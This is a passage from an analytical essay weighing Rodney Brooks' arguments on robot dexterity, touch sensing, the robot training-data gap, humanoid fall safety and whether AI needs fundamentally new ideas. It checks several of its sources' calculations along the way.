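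Brooks criticised Figure and Tesla's plan to have robots learn from video of people using their own hands. Physical Intelligence's data came instead from people operating its robots, so every recording showed the robot's own gripper and included the movements that produced the result. A robot that learns from video of a person has to work out how the hand's movements correspond to its own, and it sees the bread squashed by human fingers rather than by its own gripper. The December results therefore show that a robot can manage without touch sensors, but not that it can learn by watching people.

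The robots also lacked human-like hands. They were arms with grippers, some on wheeled bases. Brooks predicts in the essay that within fifteen years the machines people call humanoids will have wheels for feet, one to three arms, and often parallel grippers for hands. The robots that did so well on Holson's list look a lot like that. Holson prefers what he calls centaur robots, with arms and a head on a wheeled base, partly because a two-legged robot falls over if it loses power.

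This leaves the hardest part of dexterity largely untested. People constantly shift objects within one hand, as when they move a key from the palm to the fingertips, and a two-fingered gripper can hardly do this. The robots also trained on each task separately, with the objects and surroundings they would face. Holson warned that a robot might fail with a different table, lighting or sock. He said each step towards handling more variety seems to take about ten times as much data.

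Even so, Holson has shortened his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. He expects work on reliability and safety to take most of that time, and compares home robots with Waymo's driverless cars, which were on public roads in 2009, though Waymo did not sell him a ride until 2024.

### Plans that touch adjusts

Brooks also argues that companies would be teaching robots the wrong thing even if they had the right data. Most robot training produces a policy, a rule that turns whatever the sensors are reporting at that moment into the next movement:

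next movement = policy(current sensor readings)

He thinks people often do something different. They follow a plan with several steps, and what they feel adjusts how they carry out each step or tells them to go back to an earlier one:

next movement = policy(current sensor readings, current step of the plan)

The match videos illustrate planning better than they illustrate the need for touch. When the woman couldn't pick up a match, she stopped grabbing at them, straightened the ones in the box and tried again. She was carrying out a plan and changed it when she failed, though nothing she could see at that moment forced her to. Brooks suggests that a robot would have to learn both how to plan a series of subtasks and how touch should alter the plan. He presents this as a likely account of human skill, based on his own experience and some of Johansson's work.

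Many chores need less planning than this suggests, because the scene shows what to do next. A slice of bread half covered in peanut butter needs peanut butter on the other half. Brooks relied on this with Herbert, his can-collecting robot, so it is odd for him to treat direct links between sensing and action as a basic flaw in today's robots.

Still, some tasks require memory. A robot that is cooking can't always see whether it has already added the salt. Chris Paxton disagrees with the dexterity essay overall, but in *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?* he says there are good reasons for Brooks' argument about missing touch data, and that vision-language-action models are "actually quite bad" at tasks requiring even a very short memory.

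Paxton also worries that learning from demonstrations may never reach the success rates and quality that people need, a concern he says keeps him up at night. He points out that each household has its own changing set of dishes that can't go in the dishwasher, so even a robot with perfect hands could ruin good knives. These objections differ from Brooks' in that they concern reliability and local knowledge. A sense of touch would only partly help with reliability and wouldn't tell a robot which dishes to keep out of the dishwasher.

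Developers have since started to address the memory problem. In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a system that gives its models short-term and long-term memory, which it says lets them carry out complex tasks lasting more than ten minutes. A robot with a memory can keep track of where it is in a plan, so this part of Brooks' criticism describes a limitation of 2025 more than a permanent limitation of the approach. The other part, that touch should adjust the plan, doesn't apply to a robot with no touch sensors.

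### Harder challenges and further results

The orange did not last long either. In April 2026 the Chinese company Xingdong Era had a robot peel one without tools, according to GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026). Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* gives times for this and two other tasks:

| Task | Xingdong Era | Physical Intelligence |
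|---|---|---|
| Peel an orange | 1 min 47 s, by hand | 2 min 46 s, with a tool |
| Use a key | 49 s | 66 s |
| Turn a sock inside out | 1 min 4 s, from 120 demonstrations | Slower, from 176 demonstrations |

Machine Heart attributes the improvement to extensive earlier training, better attention to visual details such as a keyhole in glaring light, and a system that plans the next stretch of movement before finishing the current one. It does not list touch sensing among the reasons. The times come from successful runs and don't show how often the robot fails, so the robots may be faster without being more dependable.

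Holson had called peeling an orange "super tricky" because it requires high force and high precision at the fingertips. He and Brooks both thought robots would need better sensing before they could do such tasks, and robot makers have again moved faster than expected.

By then Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, had set fifteen harder challenges. Several, such as catching an egg thrown from at least three feet away or throwing a yo-yo, require fast movement, which none of the original tasks did. Others depend on the fingers of one hand, such as turning to page 67 of a paperback the robot is holding, or sorting five playing cards without showing them to an opponent. The robot is allowed 46 minutes to fit a duvet cover because Holson took so long to do it himself. Readers had complained that in the earlier cleaning tasks robots could wave a sponge about without cleaning much, so he added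 a large ketchup spill that the robot must remove without leaving residue.

Holson described the robots of the time as having "the dexterity of a three year old with the patience of a computer", which is a good summary of the first results. Patience explains many of them, because a robot that can take ten times as long as a person can make many small corrections by sight. It helps less when the object is moving quickly, such as an egg in the air.

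There are signs that the challenges on the second list will remain unsolved for longer. One of its silver challenges is to hammer a nail flush with a piece of wood. Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress — and flaws* (2026) reported in August that humanoids at a competition broke records in sprints and other sports but struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails. A hammer blow delivers its force all at once, so a robot has little chance to see how the nail and wood respond and adjust its movement. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, wrote after such competitions that robots must learn to notice when something has gone wrong and recover without human help. He thinks humanoids are still a very long way from helping in homes, though the money now being invested in them might speed this up.

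Brooks has held his position since December. Ten days after Physical Intelligence published its results, he repeated in his January scorecard that robot training neglects force. In April he told Scientific American that a humanoid's half marathon showed nothing useful, because the robot ran a course mapped in advance and had no real interaction with people. He called it another case of people mistaking performance for competence.

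Brooks could say the same about the household challenges, and he would be partly right, because a robot that turns one kind of sock inside out on one table may not be able to do the laundry. But this reply is weaker here than it is for running. Physical Intelligence did not choose the tasks, which varied widely, and one basic model learned each of them with a few hours of extra data. Brooks had also endorsed the tasks as examples of what robots trained in the current way could not do.

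### Robots with touch sensors

If cameras can do this much, robots might do still better with touch. Engineers have been working on touch sensors for years, and one of the best known uses a camera. MIT's *giving robots sense touch* describes this sensor, GelSight, which is a block of clear rubber with a painted face. When an object presses into the paint, coloured lights shine on the paint from different angles, and a small camera on the far side of the block records the colours. A computer then uses the colours to work out the three-dimensional shape of the dent.

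In an early test, the sensor let a robot plug in a USB cable. The position of the robot's grip on the plug varied by about 3 millimetres, but the socket allowed an error of only about 1 millimetre. According to MIT's *fingertip sensor gives robot unprecedented dexterity*, the robot felt for the raised USB symbol on the plug, used it to calculate the plug's position in its grip, and then inserted the plug.

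GelSight uses a camera to watch a rubber pad squash, but the camera is inside the fingertip, where nothing can block its view. This makes Brooks' division between vision and touch less clear-cut than his essay suggests. It also qualifies his third premise, because the sensor produces ordinary images, which a computer can store and learn from like any others. Engineers still lack a common format for touch, a large collection of recordings, and a way to play them back to a person's skin.

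Brooks himself cites a promising way to collect such data, from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. A person wears a glove-like device with a robot hand attached about 10 centimetres from their own, and moves the robot's fingers by moving their own. The system records data from the robot hand's touch sensors along with the movements the person chose. Brooks originally wrote that the device also stimulated the wearer's fingertips. After a reader queried this, he checked with Agrawal and corrected the text to say that the wearer feels forces only at the joints.

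Other researchers have built robots that rely on touch where cameras would fail, such as the hand described in DSIAC's *highly dexterous robot hand can operate in the dark just like humans*. *Do Androids Dream of Tactile Data?* reports that a team led by Carnegie Mellon University has combined touch sensing with whole-body control and prediction to help humanoids handle objects more naturally.

Figure, one of the two companies Brooks had criticised, has added touch as well. In early 2026 it introduced Helix 02, which controls a whole humanoid with neural networks. In one demonstration the robot worked by itself for four minutes and made 61 movements in a row, using its hips and feet as well as its hands. Figure credits the robot's dexterity to touch sensors and to cameras in its palms. Because the company added both, the demonstration can't show how much either contributed. The additions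 suggest that Figure no longer considers ordinary video sufficient, if it ever did. Brooks had allowed that the companies might not be revealing everything they were doing.

These examples show that touch sensors can be useful, especially for precise insertion and work in the dark. To find out how much they help with ordinary chores, researchers need to train the same robot separately with and without the sensors, then compare the two versions on the same tasks. Otherwise a better result may come from a better hand, more data or a newer model.

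Cost also favours cameras. Mike Xia, whose company Anvil Robotics sells robots, says a complete camera costs about $12, while a sensor that measures force and twisting costs thousands of dollars. Sacra's *Mike Xia, CEO of Anvil Robotics, on humanoid vs. non-humanoid robots* concludes that developers favour cameras mainly because camera data is cheap to collect, not because they are convinced that vision is enough. Holson also describes touch sensors as expensive, delicate and far behind cameras. Some researchers told Fernholz that they could add touch sensors if vision proved insufficient, though it is unclear whether the sensors would be cheap enough for the companies to make money. So the popularity of cameras is poor evidence that robots can do without touch.

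## Whether more data will do for robots what it did for language

Language models became fluent after training on more text than a person could read in hundreds of lifetimes. Many robot makers expect that training on enough recordings of physical work will make robots similarly capable. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, agrees, provided the training starts from plenty of real robot data. Brooks doubts it. He wrote in January that machine learning will not give robots the force sensing and control they need to help a frail person out of bed, because that requires solving open problems in design, materials and engineering.

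### How a vision-language-action model learns

Developers usually start with a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web. At this stage it has not been trained to control a robot.

Imitation comes next. A person teleoperates a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images, the instruction and the position of every motor. The model then learns to reproduce the movements.

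TWIML AI's *π0*, an interview with Levine, outlines the design of Physical Intelligence's first model. It joins a vision-language model to a second network, the action expert, which produces movements by diffusion, a technique also used in image generators. During training, a program mixes each recorded movement with random numbers:

mixture = *t* × recorded movement + (1 − *t*) × random number

Here *t* is between 0 and 1. In one common version, the network has to estimate the recorded movement minus the random number. Suppose a person turned a joint by 8 degrees, the random number is −4 and *t* is 0.5. The mixture is 2, halfway from −4 to 8, and the right answer is 8 − (−4), or 12. To control a robot, the program starts with only random numbers and uses the network's estimates to change them in small steps until they form a movement.

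Diffusion avoids the problem of averaging demonstrations. If half the demonstrators reached around a cup to the left and half to the right, a network that learned the average movement would knock the cup over. Diffusion can produce either movement, depending on the random numbers it starts with.

In Automated's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), Levine says the model's output is a list of about 38 numbers, enough for the most complicated robot the company has controlled. For a simpler robot, the unused numbers are zeros. Nobody specifies which robot the model is controlling, so it has to infer this from the camera images.

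The last stage is practice. Physical Intelligence's researchers use reinforcement learning to take robots beyond what they can learn by imitation, according to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*. Levine told Patel that this has to come after imitation, because a robot that knows nothing about a task takes far too long to learn from its own attempts. People also correct the robot by taking over the controls or telling it what it should have done. Levine looks for tasks the robot does fairly well but sometimes gets wrong, since it learns little from repeating a success.

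### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that developers can collect enough of this data soon. *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view everything used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time contained about one year of recordings.

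Goldberg credits the conversion to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence and does not work it out, but ordinary figures give a similar result. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, assumes 1.3 tokens per word and a reading speed of 300 words a minute. For 20 trillion tokens, a realistic amount for a recent model, that gives

20 × 10¹² ÷ 1.3 ÷ 300 ≈ 5.1 × 10¹⁰ minutes ≈ 97,500 years

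of reading without sleep. The 1.4 trillion tokens used for Chinchilla would take only about 6,800 years. The size of the gap therefore depends a lot on which language model robots are supposed to match.

The comparison also treats an hour of reading as equal to an hour of robot operation, and nobody knows whether it is. Consecutive camera images are nearly identical, so an hour of robot data may contain less information than an hour of text. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg says he thinks robots will need more data than language models did. On the other hand, a robot that cleans kitchens might need less, because it doesn't have to know history or chemistry.

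Goldberg writes that, at current collection rates, a general-purpose robot will be available in 100,000 years. This is the weakest part of his argument, because many people can collect data at once. The data gap is about 877 million hours. If 100,000 people each recorded 2,000 hours a year, they would close it in about four and a half years. At $20 an hour, their wages would total $17.5 billion, roughly what Anthropic now spends on computing in six months. The robots would cost extra, but the sum is no longer absurd for this industry.

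Data collection has accelerated. In November 2025, three months after Goldberg's editorial, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours (about 31 years) of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. By April 2026 the company had more than half a million hours, or 57 years, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. People had made recordings by doing manual tasks with pincers attached to their hands, so the company did not need a robot for every hour of data.

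At that pace, the total would reach 100,000 years of data in about five more years. But this projection is based on only two data points, fewer than Brooks had for the iPod.

### More robots, simulation and video

*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* tries to calculate how quickly a company could collect 2 trillion useful tokens, the amount used to train the language model Llama 2. It counts just one useful token per camera frame, at ten frames a second, because robot data is so repetitive. A single robot running day and night would need about 6,340 years. Allowing for time when the robot does nothing worth recording, the essay raises this to 70,000 years, and then reduces it again:

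70,000 years ÷ 1,000 robots ÷ 10 for simulation ÷ 10 for video = 0.7 years

The last two steps are wrong. The essay assumes ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every year of robot data. Including the year of robot data, that makes 21 years of data, not 100, so the project would take about 3.3 years. That is still short enough to support the essay's conclusion that a company with around a billion dollars could do it.

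A more serious problem is that the different kinds of data may not be interchangeable. The essay bases its ratios on experiments that mixed them, such as one that used 1,000 simulated demonstrations alongside 10 real ones. That experiment doesn't show that the simulated demonstrations were as good as another 990 real ones. The essay acknowledges that robots may need far more real data if contact between a gripper and an object turns out to be the hard part.

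Robots already at work could supply some real data. Factories had more than four million industrial arms in 2023, but most repeat the same movements in the same place, and companies save little of what they record. Goldberg suggests starting with jobs where the robot does the same task with varying objects. Engineers would use conventional methods, such as calculating a path from measured positions, to make the robots reliable enough to sell. The robots would then collect data as they worked, which engineers would use to extend them to related jobs.

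Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, which sells parcel-sorting machines and follows this plan. Its machines collected 22 years' worth of data in four years. This is good evidence that customers will pay for robots that collect data, but data from sorting parcels is unlikely to teach a robot much about handling socks. Goldberg accepts Sutton's view that learning from data will eventually do better than conventional engineering, but he disagrees with the humanoid companies about when that will happen.

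Simulation is much faster. The MIT roboticist Pulkit Agrawal says three hours of it can produce 100 days of data, according to OPB's *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (2025). Simulation has worked well for drones and walking robots. Handling objects is harder to simulate because small errors in friction or in the way a material bends can change the outcome. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The RAI Institute, which does robotics research, also finds simulated physics weakest for flexible objects and rapidly changing contact, both of which are involved in folding laundry.

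YouTube alone has about 35,000 years of video of people, by Goldberg's count, but a flat picture does not show exactly where the fingers are in three dimensions. A robot with a simple gripper also can't copy the way a hand grasps something.

*Imitating What Works* (2026) tackles both problems without any robot data. It separates grasping an object from moving it afterwards, so the robot can learn the movement from video and the grasp in another way. The system uses simulation to filter out poor examples and a second model to score possible grasps. This cleverly uses one imperfect source to correct another, though it covers only tasks that involve grasping.

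### Levine's argument against substitutes

Levine calls simulation, human video and hand-held grippers substitutes for real robot data. His essay *Sporks of AGI* compares them to the spork, which is neither a good spoon nor a good fork. The argument runs as follows:

1. A substitute is useful only where it resembles the real task, and people have to design the resemblance, for example by deciding how a human hand corresponds to a gripper.
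2. As models become more capable, they get better at telling the substitute from the real thing, so less of what they learn carries over.
3. Developers can hide the differences from the model, but this weakens its ability to make distinctions it needs in the real world.
4. Therefore, substitutes can add to real robot data but cannot replace it.

Patel asked Levine why robots do not learn more from simulation, as pilots do. Levine replied that pilots use a flight simulator well because they know they will have to fly a real plane. A model trained on a mixture of data has no such goal, and is more like someone who has mastered a flying game and then has to take over a real cockpit. Levine thinks a model that had already learned a lot from real data could make better use of a simulator. Language models developed in this order, with human text first and machine-made examples later.

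One reader of Levine's essay called the argument a tautology, since the best thing to train on is obviously the task itself. The reader thought the useful question was how much real data a robot needs, since a tennis player can develop most of their skill in drills before moving on to strong opponents. Levine replied that, of the readers who found the essay obvious, about half thought it was obviously right and half thought it was obviously wrong.

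The second step is the most doubtful. Physical Intelligence has reported that its models gain the ability to learn from people as they improve. When a model had trained on robot data from enough different places, tasks and machines, adding video of people nearly doubled its performance in situations that only the video covered. Models with less varied robot training gained much less. So a more capable model gained more from the substitute, not less. The result still supports Levine's practical advice to collect varied robot data first.

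The result is also awkward for Brooks, who had criticised Figure and Tesla for expecting robots to learn from video of people, because video evidently can teach a robot something about a new situation. But the robot in these experiments had already learned to control its own body, so the result doesn't show that robots can learn from video alone.

### World models

Some developers hope to get around the shortage of data with a world model, a system that predicts what will happen next:

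next situation = model(current situation, action)

A robot with a good world model could simulate several ways of picking up a cup and use the one that didn't spill. It could also practise in the model for millions of hours.

Brooks calls these ambitions reasonable but says people define the term to suit themselves. He is scathing about plans to learn world models by having AI agents play video games. A game already contains its world's geometry and the code for its physics. He calls it "just wacky" to spend tens of millions of dollars extracting these by machine learning when a company could read or license the source code.

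He is right if the aim is to recover the physics of the game. But a developer may want a network that can look at any scene and predict what will happen, and no game's source code can do that for an unfamiliar kitchen. Games could provide inexpensive training data for this kind of prediction. They would be a poor source of data on friction or soft materials, though, because game programmers simplify the physics to make it run quickly, and a network would learn those simplifications.

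Levine is more hopeful about learned models. He expects them to produce better practice material than hand-written simulators, since a good model may capture more fine physical detail than any programmer could write down. But he agrees that a system can't learn anything new about the world from experience it generates itself, though it can use that experience to rehearse and compare possible actions. A world model can therefore help a robot get more out of its data, but a robot that has never handled wet soap can't find out how slippery it is by simulating it.

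### What the scaling results measure

The scaling laws for language predict how well a model guesses the next token. For robots, researchers have measured both how well a model predicts the next movement and how often a robot succeeds, and these two measures are easy to confuse.

A robot's success rate in unfamiliar places is the measure closest to what a buyer wants. In the 2024 study *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Fanqi Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and tested robots more than 15,000 times. Performance in new places, with new objects, improved roughly as a power law with the number of places and objects in the training data. More demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. For two tasks, pouring water and positioning a computer mouse, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for a success rate of about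 90 percent.

This makes Goldberg's gap look less important, because the gap is measured in hours, and an hour in a new kitchen may teach a robot far more than another hour in the old one. Similarly, in simulated experiments with walking robots, controllers trained on many different robot bodies coped with unfamiliar bodies much better than controllers given more data from the same few. But pouring water and moving a mouse are simple tasks, and nobody has found how many kitchens a robot would have to see before it could clean any kitchen.

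Generalist AI's GEN-0, from November 2025, had far more data, but the company measured a different outcome, the error in the model's next movement. Its scaling law predicts this error, after further training for a particular set of tasks, from the number of recordings in the initial training. The company can use the formula to estimate how much more data it needs to reach a given error, as language developers do. The formula doesn't predict how often the robot will finish the job. An error of a few millimetres that wouldn't matter in wiping a table could keep the robot from getting a key into a lock.

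Generalist AI later acknowledged that GEN-0 was not good enough for commercial use. GEN-0's successor, GEN-1, appeared in April 2026. According to company figures reported by The Robot Report, GEN-1 had an average success rate of 99 percent on tasks where earlier models managed 64 percent, worked about three times as fast, and needed only one hour of robot data for each result.

This is a big improvement, and it matters more commercially than any scaling law. A robot that packs a box every minute would fail about five times in an eight-hour shift at a 99 percent success rate, compared with about 170 times at 64 percent. But more data probably wasn't the only cause. Generalist's collection roughly doubled while the failure rate fell from 36 percent to 1 percent, and the company also credits better algorithms. Each task had its own hour of robot training, so the 99 percent figure measures reliability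 at practised tasks, not success at new ones.

GEN-1 is also the best evidence against Levine's order of training. Its developers relied heavily on recordings of people wearing pincers, which he counts as a substitute for robot data, and needed very little data from the robot. He could answer that these recordings are about as good as a substitute can be, because the pincers touch real objects and closely resemble the robot's gripper. That is probably why the recordings work, which suggests that data is useful to the extent that it matches the robot's task, whether or not a robot recorded it.

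### When a walking robot falls

Some problems with humanoids have little to do with how much they have learned. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking humanoid. People store energy in their tendons and reuse it at the next step, but most humanoids are stiff and keep their balance with powerful electric motors. If one starts to fall, its motors may already have put a lot of energy into its legs, which can then swing freely and hit anyone nearby.

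Brooks argues that the danger grows steeply with a robot's size. Doubling every length in a robot multiplies its volume and mass by eight (2³). He concludes that it then needs eight times the energy, and that people should not take the apparent safety of small humanoids as reassurance about larger ones.

His conclusion is sound but his derivation is not quite right. He starts from the force needed to give the robot the same acceleration, which does grow eightfold. Energy is force multiplied by distance, however, and the distances have doubled too. Eight is the right figure for legs that swing at the same speed, because their energy is half the mass times the speed squared. If the whole robot simply topples over, the energy released is

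energy = mass × gravity × height of the centre of mass

Doubling a robot's size multiplies its mass by eight and its height by two, which multiplies the energy released in a fall by 16. A robot 1.7 metres tall that weighs 70 kilograms, with its centre of mass halfway up, would release about 580 joules, while a half-size copy would release about 36.

In his January scorecard, Brooks wrote that the danger from a falling robot grows roughly as the cube of its weight. This must be a slip, since a robot of the same shape and twice the height would weigh eight times as much and so be 512 times as dangerous. For robots of the same shape, the energy of a fall grows only a little faster than weight.

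How badly a robot injures someone depends on padding, hard edges and where it hits them, as well as on energy. Makers can also build a full-size robot with less mass. Brooks says many are doing so, but points out that such robots can't carry much or support an elderly person, one of the main reasons for wanting a humanoid at home.

More training data can make falls rarer, and perhaps teach a robot to fall less dangerously, but it can't make a 70-kilogram robot lighter. It also doesn't solve the problem of the emergency stop. Industrial robots have a red button that cuts power to the motors, and a two-legged robot that loses power falls over. At Rethink, Brooks' engineers dealt with a similar danger in robot arms by using the current from the unpowered motors as a brake, so the arms came down slowly. Humanoid makers still need an equivalent for a machine balancing on two feet.

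A commenter who appeared to speak for Agility Robotics replied to Brooks that factories can keep humanoids physically separate from people, as they already do with other robots. The commenter called 24 months, a period that ends in September 2027, a conservative estimate for making a humanoid safe enough to work among people in industry. Separation is a reasonable answer for a factory, but it wouldn't work for a robot that helps people get out of the bath.

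### The Beijing games

The second World Humanoid Robot Games took place before an audience in Beijing in August 2026. Roberts reports that more than 2,000 robots competed in 50 events, up from about 500 robots and 25 events the year before. The robots had to have two arms and two legs, carry their own power and have no trailing cables.

Two robots ran 100 metres in less time than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds, the faster one in 9.39. Another ran 400 metres in 39.7 seconds, more than three seconds faster than the men's world record. This is major progress in locomotion, where simulation works best. It also makes Brooks' warning about safety more urgent. A 70-kilogram robot running at the average speed of the 9.39-second run would carry nearly 4,000 joules, almost seven times the energy of the same robot falling over.

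Half of the events had no equivalent in human athletics. They included sorting books, laying bricks, tending a garden and picking up beans with tweezers. Roberts found these more revealing than the races, because small problems such as a cable at the wrong angle or a shifted package could make a robot fail. He still thinks it is harder to build a humanoid that can reliably load and unload a dishwasher than a spacecraft that takes people to the Moon.

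The games are useful evidence because the robots' makers could not edit out the failures. But the games test humanoids, and many of the best results in handling objects come from arms with grippers, often on a fixed or wheeled base. Physical Intelligence has one robot assembling boxes for a chocolate factory across the street and another making coffee in its office. Levine describes both as experiments rather than serious commercial efforts.

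Levine told Automated that basic movements are no longer his main difficulty. In a recent test, a robot washed a plate, dropped it on the floor, picked it up and put it away with the clean ones. He is fairly optimistic about fixing such mistakes, because avoiding them takes the kind of common sense that language models already have, and a person can correct the robot by telling it to wash the plate again.

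## What would count as a new idea, and whether one is needed

Levine expects to fix many of his robots' remaining mistakes with methods he already has, while Brooks expects AI to need ideas that nobody has found yet. Brooks' claim is hard to test until someone says how new an idea has to be. Hardly anybody would disagree with him if a better way of filtering training data counts, but if only discoveries like Turing's theory of computation count, the claim is bold and may well be false.

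### Grades of novelty

Ideas can be sorted by how much of an AI system they change:

| Grade | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Training recipe | The data, and how developers train the network | Chinchilla's balance of size and data; reinforcement learning on reasoning |
| Architecture | How the units connect | Convolutional networks (1979); the transformer (2017) |
| Neuron model | What each unit calculates | The linear threshold unit (1960) |
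| Principle | The theory that explains what the system is doing | Computation (1936) |

Developers made the reasoning models of late 2024 by applying a new training method, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, to the kind of network they already had.

The transformer is an architecture. In his January 2025 scorecard, Brooks describes it as "layer upon layer of linear neurons" and places the detail in how the layers connect. This is nearly right, but an ordinary unit's weights stay fixed once training ends, while a transformer also calculates some weights afresh for every text. It gives each word two lists of numbers, a query *q* and a key *k*, and compares them:

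weight of word *j* for word *i* = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / Σₗ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₗ)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. (Real systems also divide this score by a constant.) If a text has only two words, and a word's scores with them are 2 and 0, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. A linear threshold unit never multiplies one input by another like this, so the transformer slightly changed what the parts of a network calculate. A replacement for the neuron could also arrive as part of a new architecture, and people might not agree that it had arrived.

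A change that ranks low as a new idea can still have a large effect. For example, progress on Epoch AI's capabilities index sped up considerably after reasoning models appeared. Backpropagation is hard to classify because it is a way of training models, but nearly every later method depends on it.

### What Brooks thought was missing in 2001

Brooks has been asking what AI lacks for at least 25 years. Brooks (2001), in *The relationship between matter and life*, an essay for *Nature*, asked why nobody had built anything that people would mistake for a living organism for more than an instant. He considered four explanations:

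1. Researchers have a few parameters wrong.
2. Their models are too simple and need more of the parts they already have.
3. Their computers are too slow.
4. Their models lack something fundamental that nobody has imagined.

Brooks thought wrong parameters were an unlikely explanation. Neural networks might work better with five layers than with the usual three, for example, but he expected that somebody would already have stumbled on such a setting. He also doubted that models of so many different aspects of biology were all just too simple.

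He had Deep Blue as a recent example of what computing power could do. It worked essentially the same way as the versions Kasparov had played in the late 1980s, but it was now so fast that it seemed to Kasparov to have a plan.

Brooks illustrated what a missing fundamental would be like by imagining programmers who simulate falling objects without knowing about mass. Their simulation looks right until objects collide. The missing thing might be "new stuff", such as the quantum effects in nerve cells that the physicist Roger Penrose had proposed to explain consciousness, or it might be new mathematics. Brooks suspected that scientists who came across a working computer without ever having heard of one would have to invent the notion of computation before they could explain it. Yet a good mathematician of the late nineteenth century could have learned that notion in a few days, and the idea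 missing from biology might be equally undramatic. Chaos theory and several other candidates had already proved disappointing.

Brooks wrote that if any of the first three explanations was right, progress would be rapid once somebody found what to fix, and the details would surprise nobody. That fits 2012 quite well, when networks with about a dozen layers, many more training pictures and faster chips transformed image labelling using ideas about thirty years old. Brooks had suggested that general object recognition might need a new principle, but it didn't. He was right about Go, though. He wrote that brute-force search alone would never play it well, even on a computer as powerful as the brain, and the programs that mastered it also had to learn.

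His question about living things is still open. In the abstract of his seminar *Living Machines*, Brooks (2002) notes that researchers know roughly how a bacterium works but have no real idea how to build a living machine. In Edge's *A Talk with Rodney Brooks*, he admits that the search for a framework beyond computation may be "wishful thinking".

Researchers can explain any failure by saying that a principle is missing, so that explanation is a poor guide to what they should try next. The history of object recognition is a reason to try more layers, data and computing power before concluding that one is missing.

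### Whether language models succeeded deep learning

On January 1, 2018, Brooks forecast that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He added that someone was already working on it and that papers about it already existed. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* still lists the forecast with the same dates in its shortened tables.

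Brooks counts the forecast as met by large language models, which became the big thing in 2023. The transformer paper had appeared six months before he made the forecast. He says he got the year right by luck and had no idea the big thing would be language models. At the start of 2023 he still thought it might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules.

The timing was impressive, but the words "beyond deep learning" don't clearly fit language models. These models are deep networks trained by backpropagation, and Brooks writes in the same scorecard that developers built them on top of such networks, with many more layers. The forecast came true if it was about what would excite the public and investors, but it is still open, with a year left, if it was about technology.

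The answer affects his larger claim. If language models are a successor to deep learning, then a new architecture counts as a new idea, and AI has been getting such ideas without abandoning its methods. If they are an instance of deep learning, which fits the facts better, then one approach has gone from labelling pictures to solving famous problems in mathematics, and it had much further to go than Brooks expected when he forecast its successor.

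### The neuron of 1960

In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), Brooks expects "small and impactful academic forays" into systems well beyond the linear threshold unit. He predicts that there will be several candidates by 2036 but no clear winner.

Today's networks still consist mostly of linear threshold units, which pass a weighted sum of their inputs through a function. In Widrow's 1960 version, the output could only be −1 or +1. Modern networks use a function without a sudden jump because backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error. With Widrow's function, a small change usually has no effect, so the calculation would give no basis for choosing whether to raise or lower the weight.

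A single unit is very limited. With suitable weights it can respond when both of two inputs are 1, or when at least one of them is, but it can't respond only when exactly one is. That would require all of these:

*w*₁ + *a*₀ > 0

*w*₂ + *a*₀ > 0

*a*₀ ≤ 0

*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *a*₀ ≤ 0

Adding the first two lines gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*a*₀ > 0. Since *a*₀ is zero or negative, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *a*₀ must also be positive, which contradicts the last line. Three units can do it together. One detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and the third responds when only the "at least one" unit is active.

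Mathematicians proved in the late 1980s that a large enough network of simple units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range to any desired accuracy. A better neuron therefore wouldn't let networks calculate anything previously impossible. It could let them do the same calculation with far less computation, or make it easier for training to find the right weights. Brooks' reasons for wanting a replacement also concern efficiency, so his forecast about neurons is not evidence of a limit to what present methods can achieve.

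Brooks calls these units "extraordinarily primitive" compared with what neuroscience has learned since 1960. Real neurons send pulses whose timing can matter, and their connections change while they work. Intelligence may depend on some of these features, or they may just be how biology produces it. Brooks made a similar inference from human biology about colour constancy and touch, and machines needed less of both than he thought.

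The forecast is safe, because a replacement would have to beat networks that already have enormous budgets, on chips built for those networks' arithmetic. Brooks wrote in August 2026 that research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. He also wrote that the research behind language models took sixty years, which is consistent with counting from Widrow's neuron of 1960. Once an idea works, he says, a "gold rush" often follows, with major tweaks to essentially the same idea every six months or so. He promised to use his next yearly review to summarise some of the candidates to replace the neuron.

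### Lasting memory and continual learning

The proof about approximation applies to a network that turns a given input into an output, but Brooks also wants a system that changes with experience. In 2018 he predicted that a conversational agent with long-term context would appear in the laboratory no earlier than 2023 and be in use by 2025. In January 2026 he wrote that he had been too optimistic. He thinks language models will need "some form of episodic memory, and probably continuous model updating".

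Episodic memory is a record of particular events, such as what a user asked for last Tuesday. Software can provide much of this by saving notes, searching them later and adding the relevant ones to the text the model reads. This doesn't require a new kind of network. But keeping notes doesn't by itself make the model better at a job over time, as we expect an employee to become.

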